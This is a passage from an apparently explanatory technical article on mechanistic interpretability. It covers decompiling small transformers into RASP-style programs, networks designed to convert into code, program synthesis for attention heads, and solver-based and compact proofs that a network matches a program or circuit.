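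All 62 networks had perfect test accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which training did not achieve it. Most of the tasks also have an obvious short rule. So in many of the 30 cases where MIPS found no program, there was a compact program that agreed with the network on the test data.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, so a loop in Python is a poor match for how it works. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer and which has since grown into a family of related languages. Researchers had long known how to turn RASP programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn small transformers trained by standard methods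 into RASP programs.

A transformer represents each input symbol as a vector and adds another vector for its position. Each layer then adds its output to this sum. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small feed-forward network, called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

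D-RASP, the dialect that Huang and colleagues use, has an operation for each of these steps: `select` computes scores, `aggregate` takes the weighted average, `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, and `project` turns the result into a score for each possible next symbol.

The translation works by multiplying out sums. Let $t_i$ be a list with a 1 for the symbol at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $p_i$ do the same for the position. The vector that enters the first layer is $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. A head with matrices $Q$ and $K$ gives positions $i$ and $s$ the score

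$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K \,(Et_s + Pp_s)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each becomes one `select` line. For example, the symbol–position term is $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_s$, and the matrix in parentheses has a row for every symbol and a column for every position. The entry in the row for symbol 7 and the column for position 3 shows how strongly that symbol attends to that position. The network's internal vectors, which may have 256 entries that mean nothing individually, don't appear in the program.

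Layer normalization prevents the expansion from separating the parts of the sum. Before a head or MLP uses a vector, this step divides it by the spread of its entries, which depends on all the parts together. If a constant can replace the divisor without changing the network's answers, the step becomes linear and the expansion works again. Under that assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that the D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, they train the constants and check how often the answers change.

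### Why the exact program is enormous

The exact program quickly becomes unmanageably long as layers are added. A network with four heads per layer starts with two variables, the symbol and the position. Each head makes a new version of both, which brings the total to ten, and the MLP, which Huang and colleagues split into a separate function for each input, doubles it to twenty. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Since a head needs a `select` line for each pair of variables, each further layer multiplies the number of lines by about a hundred. A one-layer network becomes 56 lines, while a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616, of which 16 million are the `select` lines of the last layer.

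Like the lookup table and the copied weights, this program is correct but useless as an explanation. However, almost all of its lines are unnecessary. The two programs counted above came from networks trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Both shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and choose the symbol with the largest share.

Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out 16 million lines only to delete them. They start with the connections between heads and MLPs, each of which corresponds to many lines of the program, and put a gate on each one. Closing a gate replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant. Training keeps the outputs close to those of the original network and penalizes every open gate. The surviving connections are then few enough to unfold into separate variables and prune again, down to single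 `select` lines. The pruning is causal in that it keeps a line if removing it would change the output, whether or not the line looks meaningful.

They then try to replace the remaining learned parts with primitives, ready-made operations from a small library. For `select`, the library includes "same symbol" and "the position just before". For the functions at each position, it includes one that returns its input unchanged and one that replaces the largest entry with 1 and all others with 0. A primitive replaces a learned part if the program still gives nearly the same answers as before.

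Each pruning penalty gives a different trade-off between the program's length and its faithfulness to the network. Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of random inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that training scored. Decompilation succeeds if some program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, and the shortest such program is the result.

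### What the extracted programs look like

One of the networks learned to copy a list of distinct numbers, and all the operations in its program are primitives. The first attention step labels every position with the number just before it. The second finds the position whose label equals the current number and outputs the number at that position. When the network is copying 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written 23, the 6 is the entry labelled 23, so the network writes 6. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and named it an induction head.

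Another network learned strings of opening and closing brackets, written *a* and *b*, that are properly nested at most four deep. At each step it has to output the set of symbols that could come next, including an end marker. This is its whole program, with the variables renamed:

```
shares     = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores     = element_wise_op(shares)
logits     = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
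prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line has no selector, so it weights all positions equally and returns each symbol's share of the string so far, counting the start marker. The second line turns the shares into one score per symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth converts each score into a number between 0 and 1. A symbol is allowed if its number is above one half.

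The function in the second line follows three rules. An *a* is allowed if the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s is less than four, a *b* is allowed if there are more *a*s than *b*s, and the string may end if the counts are equal. The network has only shares, not counts. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit. After *aab*, the shares are 1/2 for *a*, 1/4 for *b* and 1/4 for the start marker. The shares of *a* and *b* differ by one unit, so one bracket is open.

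These rules don't appear in the code, however. The function in the second line is still a small neural network that no primitive has replaced, and Huang and colleagues infer the rules from its outputs on sample inputs. The description length of this four-line program therefore includes that network's weights. Replacing the network with the three rules would make the program compact, but it would also produce a different program, and someone would have to measure its match accuracy again.

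Across all the extracted programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest keep learned values. Huang and colleagues simplify these where they can by pushing matrix entries towards zero or whole numbers, and a person then has to interpret them from heat maps.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs right at lengths from 101 to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalized best to these lengths.

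| Kind of task | Length-generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (sorting, copying, counting and so on) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Earlier theoretical work gave reason to expect this by conjecturing that transformers length-generalize on the tasks that have short RASP programs. The recovered programs are the best evidence so far that trained transformers use such programs. The three failures on algorithmic tasks were in copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and adding binary numbers.

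Length generalization and decompilability are less closely linked than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues retrained networks on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks ten times, from different random starting points. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although neither length-generalized. On copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all ten networks length-generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

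Part of the link also comes from the success criterion. The program has to match the network on inputs up to length 150, and a network that fails beyond length 50 makes errors there that a short program is unlikely to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. Decompilation still failed badly for the other three, even though nearly all their answers in that range were correct.

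Decompilation can fail even when a network's behaviour has a very short description, so failure is not a reliable sign of a messy network. It failed for five formal languages despite length generalization, including the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. The network for that language scored 100% at every length tested, so the bracket rules above, with the maximum depth changed from four to three, would have matched it on essentially every test input. Decompilation failed in this case because no constant could replace the divisor in layer normalization.

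When decompilation works, the result seems fairly stable. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of surviving connections among them, but all ten decompiled to the same program.

### Networks built to convert into code

If an ordinary network is hard to translate into a program, one can instead train a network designed to be translated. Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen introduced Transformer Programs for this purpose in 2023, and Lee and colleagues later tested this kind of model. A Transformer Program stores each layer's outputs in separate variables, each with a limited set of values, rather than adding them to one shared vector. Training determines which variables each head and MLP reads. Every part of the trained model then corresponds directly to some Python code.

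Gradient training works by small adjustments, so it can't directly make a discrete choice such as "read variable 3". Instead, the network usually reads a blend of all the variables, and training sharpens the blend until one variable dominates. The conversion to code is exact only if this sharpening has finished, and it had not finished in Lee and colleagues' half-trained addition model.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to real numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable holds a single real number. Attention heads can only fetch a number from some position, and tiny MLPs, which usually take two numbers each, do all the arithmetic. Each choice starts as a broad blend of options, which training gradually narrows to one.

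The method then analyzes each part separately. It checks whether each attention head always reads from a fixed distance back, or always selects the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each MLP, it records inputs and outputs and runs a genetic search for a formula that fits them, which is much easier with only two inputs. It then works backwards from the output, substituting formulas for variables until only the original inputs remain.

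On the task of computing XOR for the current and previous bit, the extracted code contains a product of the two bits and a scattering of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56. After simplification and rounding, it becomes

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is exactly XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs were fractions, the formula would still return something, but it would no longer mean XOR.

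Zhang, Bi and colleagues compare their programs with the published MIPS results on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their programs were fully accurate on 20 tasks, and those from MIPS on 21. MIPS solved binary addition, while the Discrete Transformer's program reached 99% accuracy. The comparison leaves out many of the tasks that MIPS failed, because the researchers excluded rules that their formula search can't express. Their advantage is on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average or the height of a falling object, where MIPS doesn't apply and their programs came close to the right values.

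Two further experiments show how much the design determines the program. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, the network normally computes a formula with its MLPs. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues removed the MLPs, it solved the task with an attention head that picks out the larger value. In a simulation of a spring, the network normally learned to compute each position from the previous two. When they hid those two positions, it learned an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back. Changing the design is therefore useful for someone who wants a program of a particular form, but the resulting program does not show how an ordinary transformer would do the same task.

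The restrictions also reduce expressive power. Each head fetches one value and each MLP combines only a few, so a task that draws on every position may need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues have tried only small models.

### Replacing attention heads in language models

None of these methods produces a program for a whole language model, and a short one seems unlikely to exist, given how much such a model stores about the world, but parts of the model may have one. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) look for programs that reproduce the attention patterns of individual heads. A head's attention pattern is the table of weights for how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on each earlier token.

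Another language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, writes the programs. For each attention head, it receives a text summary of the strongest attention weights the network produces on simple children's stories. It then writes a Python function that predicts the head's whole attention pattern from the sentence alone, and the function can use standard tools for grammatical analysis. The model revises the function once, based on the function's best and worst predictions. Covering all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

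They score a program by dividing the overlap between the predicted and real weights by their union:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two earlier tokens and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score for that row is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. Hayes and colleagues report average scores for the best program per head of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The best program for a head was nearly always one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads do similar things and that the language model's explanation of any particular head wasn't very specific to it.

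A high score only means that the patterns look alike, so Hayes and colleagues also insert the programs into the running model, starting with the best-scoring heads. Each program replaces only the head's attention pattern and leaves unchanged the matrices that decide what information the head passes along. With programs in 25% of the heads, perplexity rose by an average of 16% in the best case. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a 16% rise is like going from ten equally likely options to between eleven and twelve. On six question-answering benchmarks, accuracy held up until 30 to 40% of the heads used programs.

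Deleting the same heads often did as little damage as replacing them with programs, so this result is weak evidence that a third of a language model can be turned into code. On the benchmarks, deletion and replacement gave nearly identical results until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-scoring programs just attend to the first token, which heads tend to do when they contribute little. With only 200 questions per benchmark, a drop of three or four percentage points would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

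The programs did better on perplexity, which is the more sensitive test. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less harm than deleting them at every level that Hayes and colleagues tried. In TinyLlama, the advantage appeared only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Inserting programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads, so the choice of program matters. The programs capture something about what these heads do, but the heads included in the headline figure of 25% are mostly those that were easy to replace.

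### What a 90% match leaves open

A program that passes the threshold for decompilation may still disagree with the network on up to one input in ten. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold "based on common sense", and their final programs match the network on 95% of inputs on average. For the comparison network, a 90% match would allow more than 100,000 disagreements.

A 90% threshold for match accuracy would also allow the wrong program. Suppose the network correctly computes whether *a* > *b* for every pair of 10-bit numbers, and consider a program that compares only the first three bits of each number, returning 1 if *a*'s are larger and 0 otherwise. This program is wrong only when the leading bits tie and *a* is larger, which happens on 65,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs. Its match accuracy is therefore 93.8%, even though it ignores 14 of the 20 input bits. A procedure that picks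 the shortest program above 90% could well choose it over the correct one.

The threshold is stricter for tasks with long outputs, because a match requires agreement at every position. With 50 positions and independent errors, a 90% match means that the program and network differ at only about one position in 500. For a task with a single answer, such as the comparison, a 90% match means that they differ on one input in ten.

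Raising the threshold has limited benefit because the disagreements may be concentrated in one kind of input. The rule "*a* is at least *b*" matches the network on 99.9% of inputs but is wrong on every tie. Both the training data and a test set of 1,000 random inputs can easily contain no ties.

Match accuracy therefore helps in choosing between candidate programs, but it is a poor way to establish that one is equivalent to the network. For the comparison network, running both on all 1,048,576 inputs would take seconds and show whether they are equivalent. Such a test is infeasible for strings of up to 150 symbols, because even with a two-symbol alphabet there are about $3 \times 10^{45}$ inputs.

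## Proving agreement on every input of a declared domain

Checking the comparison network by brute force takes 1,048,576 runs, or about 1.4 billion multiplications, and settles whether the network is equivalent to the 60-bit rule. If it isn't, the runs produce a complete list of disagreements, which may point to a better program. For example, if the network and the rule disagree on exactly the 1,024 ties, the network computes "*a* is at least *b*".

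Brute force becomes impractical soon after that. There are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. At a billion runs per second, which is much faster than any language model, checking all the three-token sequences would take a day and a half, the four-token sequences about 200 years, and the ten-token sequences about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years.

### Searching for a disagreement

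A solver searches for an input on which the network and the program differ, and tries to rule out many inputs at once. For the comparison network, the solver's formula contains 20 binary variables, the network's arithmetic, the rule, and the condition that the two outputs differ. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists establishes equivalence.

Suppose the leading bit of *a* is 1 and the leading bit of *b* is 0. Then *a* exceeds *b* whatever the other 18 bits are, so the rule outputs 1 on all 262,144 such inputs. If the solver can show that the network's score stays above its threshold for all of them, one calculation replaces running the network on each input. If it can't, it splits them by the value of another bit and tries each half separately.

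To bound the score, the solver computes a range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. A ReLU unit is easy if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input $x$ can lie anywhere between −2 and 6, a common method assumes only that the output lies in the band between $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 1.5$. The band always contains the true output, but its slack adds up over the layers. When the final range is too wide to decide the question, the solver can split the inputs further or treat the two sides of a ReLU as separate cases. With 64 units there are up to $2^{64}$ combinations of cases, so on a network this small a solver could do more work than brute force.

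A solver can compare two networks by bounding each one's output separately and subtracting, but this discards information. If both outputs range from 0 to 10 and never differ by more than 0.1, the separate ranges still allow a difference of 10. Teuber and colleagues' tool also bounds the difference between the networks at every layer. On trimmed copies of networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The method did not help with Top-1 equivalence, and the speed-up depends on the two networks having similar weights. A program rewritten as a network would rarely resemble the trained network layer by layer, so the method probably wouldn't speed up that comparison.

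Verifiers still can't handle a whole language model, even one as old as GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff (2026) work on it one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Four properties of a small circuit

Attention is harder for a solver to handle because it multiplies computed quantities together, and the fast methods only handle linear formulas. In a single-author preprint, Somani avoids this problem by making claims about small circuits and by changing a larger model.

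The main claim is that, on every input in the domain, the circuit ranks the program's answer highest among a few candidate answers. Somani calls this projected functional equivalence and adds three other properties, including edge necessity and invariance. Edge necessity means that cutting any one connection in the circuit changes the answer on at least one input, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest possible. Invariance means that inputs that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.

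The fourth property is robustness. Just before the output, the circuit holds a vector $r$, and each candidate $t$ gets the score $u_t \cdot r + b_t$. Suppose the winner $y$ leads $t$ by a margin $m$. Changing every entry of $r$ by at most ε can reduce that lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $u_y - u_t$. With two candidates, the answer is therefore safe exactly when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

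If the entries of $u_y - u_t$ are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the margin is 0.07, the answer stays the same under any change smaller than 0.02 per entry.

Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens to close quotations with the right kind of quotation mark and brackets with the right kind of bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The circuits had three and six connections, and both passed all four checks, with ε set to 0.01. Running all 128 inputs establishes equivalence, so a solver is needed only for robustness, which covers infinitely many changes to the vector.

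A proof attempt can also end without a verdict. When Somani retrained the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" on robustness for both tasks because 64 of the 128 inputs in each task were close to a switching point in the model's normalization layer. The verifier found no wrong answers, but its method couldn't analyze the calculation across that point, and a version without normalization passed.

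Another experiment shows that a solver can refute a program that agrees with all the data. Somani took circuits for two similar tasks from another group's model, fitted a small ReLU network to each circuit's answers, and searched for a program that matched it. Both programs agreed with all the examples used to find them. The bracket program then passed the solver's check on the whole bounded domain. For the quotation task, the solver found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the program answered "double" and the circuit "single". These results are weaker than a direct proof because the solver checked the fitted networks, not the circuits.

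### Building a model that can be verified

For the larger experiments, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 with attention and activation functions that suit a solver, then removed its normalization layers. Together these changes raised the validation loss from 3.134 to 3.206. Removing normalization accounted for only 0.009 of the increase.

The plan was to find a small circuit for each task and verify it. Both circuits looked exact on the pilot dataset, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. Somani then ran three rounds, each with a new test set that he had not used to choose the circuit.

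| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuit | Quotation circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

Small circuits were nearly perfect but kept failing on a few new prompts. The bracket circuit was perfect in the last round only because it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it no longer picked out a subset of them. Both tasks amount to finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference seems to come from how this model spreads the two computations over its parts, not from one task being harder.

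Somani then treated the 1,280 prompts from the last round as the whole domain, holding none back for testing, and replaced the attention patterns of the two heads in the quotation circuit with short programs. Each program picks positions using only the tokens and their order, which removes the products that are hard for solvers to handle.

Putting a program into a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In the small, 8,000-parameter model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the model rely on the heads that the programs had replaced, the computation moved to another head. The model passed all four checks only after Somani made the training stricter and replaced that head with a program too. In the large model, two runs of 10,000 steps failed to reach exact agreement. A further attempt reached it,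 but deleting both programs then changed none of the answers.

An audit of the model from before the programs went in showed why. Without the two heads, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so another route already existed, and retraining had only extended it to the remaining 24. To prevent this, Somani froze every weight except those that carry the programs' output to the rest of the model. Deleting the programs after training then leaves exactly the same model as deleting them before training, so training can't have created a new route around them.

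One of the two heads was unnecessary. The final circuit goes from the input embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the output scores, and it passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The smallest change that could flip any answer was 0.015 per entry, above the required 0.01. Once the prompt is fixed, the whole circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions, so the solver established equivalence by calculating each of the 1,280 cases, without any search.

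This result applies to a model that Somani modified to verify it. It doesn't show that the original model had a three-connection circuit or that its attention followed the program. The older route also remains. Somani kept a counterexample from outside the domain, a synthetic input of at most three tokens, and has not yet verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

### From sample points to regions

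A list of prompts makes a poor domain for images, because changing one pixel slightly gives an image that isn't on the list. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that agree with the full network throughout a region around each sample image. For a network $f_G$, a circuit $f_C$ and sample images $x_1, \dots, x_k$, they require

$$\forall z \in \bigcup_{j} B_\epsilon(x_j), \quad \lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert_p \leq \delta$$

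Here $B_\epsilon(x_j)$ contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_j$, and δ is the largest allowed difference between the circuit's and the network's output scores. If every score meets this limit, the circuit and the network choose the same class wherever the network's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 2δ.

To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time. It deletes a component if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance when that component's output is fixed at zero. The usual method works the same way but checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs.

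Hadad and colleagues compared the two methods on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images from taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). They took the networks and region sizes from the field's annual verification competition. Each figure below is an average over 100 circuits. They measured circuit size in neurons for MNIST and in image filters for the others.

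| Dataset | Time, sampling | Size, sampling | Within tolerance on whole region, sampling | Time, with proof | Size, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, even though they had passed on the samples. All the circuits found with proofs stay within the tolerance by construction. They are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but finding one takes three to fifty minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

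Fixing the deleted components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certified circuits that stay within the tolerance for every value the deleted components could take on inputs in the region. This took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Circuits found by fixing the deleted components at zero or at their averages passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

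Deleting components one at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose a network computes $x_2$ and the remaining circuit computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where ⊕ is XOR. Deleting any one of the three terms gives the wrong function, so the search stops, even though deleting both copies of $x_1$ would leave a correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to pass both kinds of test, under certain conditions on the regions. Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components may exist.

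These proofs compare a network with a circuit inside it, so relating the network to a program also requires comparing the program with the circuit. If the program stays within a second tolerance δ′ of the circuit on the same region, it stays within δ + δ′ of the network there. The proofs cover only the regions around the chosen images, not the space between them.

Ladner and Althoff apply similar methods to language models. Interpretability researchers often study a layer through a stand-in, which is a second network trained to imitate the layer or reconstruct its output. The stand-in's units are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff swap words in a sentence for synonyms, record the resulting vectors at a given layer of GPT-2, and bound the stand-in's error over the whole region between those vectors. In an early layer, they typically proved that the error stays below 1 in every entry, though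 synonyms alone can shift GPT-2's vectors by that much. The proven bounds were larger in later layers. Direct searches also found larger errors there, so the increase isn't only due to loose bounds.

Training the stand-in with the verifier's bounds in mind reduced the proven error by about 90% in the layer tested. Covering the whole model would require chaining the layers, so that every vector leaving one layer's region lands inside the next layer's region. The regions are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

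### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can replace most of the checking. One example is the single neuron that computes *a* − *b*, with its threshold set at 0.5. Reading its 20 weights is enough to see that the sum is at least 1 when *a* exceeds *b* and at most 0 otherwise. This proves the neuron correct on all 1,048,576 inputs without running it.

Trained weights would differ slightly from their ideal values. If each is within 0.02, the sum is off by at most 0.4, which is too little to cross the threshold, so the proof still works. If each is only within 0.03, the sum could be off by 0.6 and the proof fails, though the neuron may still be right on every input. A longer proof can settle this by adding up the individual errors. For example, if ten weights are 0.03 too high and ten are 0.03 too low, the sum is never off by more than 0.3, so the neuron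 is right on every input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this trade-off in small transformers trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Across 151 models trained from different random starting points, the average accuracy was 99.92%, or about 13,000 errors per model, so a typical model is not equivalent to the program "return the maximum". Gross and colleagues therefore try to prove a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a model gets right.

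Each proof consists of a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The argument is short and holds whatever the weights are, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The calculation can be as short as returning 0% for every model, or as long as running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy.

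The models solve the task by attending to the largest number and copying it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A number's position in the sequence hardly matters, except that the output is read at the last position, which also has a small direct effect on the answer.

The first shortcut uses only part of this explanation. Take the sequence [5, 40, 17, 12]. The model has to output 40, and 5 and 17 are distractors. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. If the model gets sequences such as [5, 40, 5, 12] and [17, 40, 17, 12] right, it must also get the original right. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one distractor. It also assumes the worst possible order. The computation it needs grows with the cube of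 the vocabulary size, while brute force on four numbers grows with at least the fourth power.

Shorter proofs bound the parts of the network separately instead of checking every combination of three numbers. They use at most two numbers at a time and take the worst case for the third.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
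| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct effect of the last number | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Also avoid the costliest steps in that simplification | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With the same amount of computation, brute force could check about four of the 16.8 million inputs. The later proofs lower the guaranteed accuracy far more for much smaller reductions in computation, and at this size the last two hardly reduce it.

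How a proof handles its worst cases can matter as much as its length. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(y) + g(y, z)$. Let $f$ be 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$, and let $g$ be 0 or 1 when $y = 0$ and 10 or 11 when $y = 1$, depending on $z$. The true minimum is 10, but minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives 0 because it uses a different $y$ for each. We can get a better bound by first moving the average of $g$ for each $y$, which is 0.5 or 10.5, from $g$ to $f$. The smallest value of $f$ plus this average is 10.5, the smallest remainder of $g$ is −0.5, and their sum is 10. Techniques like this raised the accuracy proven by the third proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

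The savings in computation are much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would take $2^{148}$ operations, about $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The three-number proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4%.

Sampling is a much easier way to estimate average accuracy. Ten thousand random sequences almost certainly give the right figure to within about 0.1 percentage points. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast episode, Gross gave Daniel Filan two reasons for using proofs anyway. The first is that proofs cover rare cases. Filan objected that someone worried about rare disasters wouldn't care about average accuracy. Gross answered that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases and take the worst in each, so one can give some cases more weight or require no failures at all, though the bounds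 may be much worse. The second reason is that a proof gives an automated system for explaining networks a target it can't cheat.

### Why small residues loosen the bound

The explanation of these transformers is very nearly complete, but the shortest proofs leave most of the models' accuracy unproven. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, every row would be the same. In the trained models, this pattern of identical rows is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The other patterns are small and don't appear to do anything useful.

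A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts, however small, take whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. For example, if 1,000 unexplained numbers are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size. The worst case is 10, and the proof has to allow for it unless it includes more information about the signs.

The gap between the worst case and the typical case grows when matrices multiply. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, each with a clear main pattern and some residue. In the real product, the residues mostly cancel. Suppose the entries of all four residues were random signs. Each multiplication sums 32 terms, so it would increase a typical entry about 5.7-fold (the square root of 32) and the worst case 32-fold. After three multiplications, the worst case would be about 180 times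 the typical value. When Gross and colleagues bounded the matrices separately, assuming the worst case for each, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

Multiplying out the matrices shows directly that the residue is small, and the computation is feasible here. But it makes the proof longer, and larger networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, so a proof also has to consider how those steps might interact. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

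The residue also affects how tight a bound a proof of fixed length can give. Among the 151 models, those whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs that relied on that pattern. This suggests using the bounds to evaluate explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses them to compare rival explanations of one kind of network.

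### Attempts to automate the proofs

Gross told Filan that the project began as a way to get proofs but became a way to measure understanding, because proofs are so hard to get. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling them, and he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Other noise is harder to remove because it comes from circuits that do something important elsewhere in the network. He thought one might have to rearrange the network so that this noise cancels systematically rather than by luck.

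He also hoped to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. He planned to use a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from a single list of features, only a few of which are active on any input. If the features didn't interact, a proof could check each feature once instead of checking every input.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross is a corresponding author, works this out. The 2026 paper bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time:

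$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and $t_l$ is the new error that the layer introduces, including any from interactions between features. If every layer can triple a difference, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81 after four layers, even if no layer introduces new error.

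The resulting bounds are still vacuous for a whole model but not for a single MLP layer, where work has focused on reducing interactions. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for about 30% of the total input from features. A training penalty on interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In one test, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved when training included a penalty, compared with 10% when it didn't.

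## Using the program in formal verification

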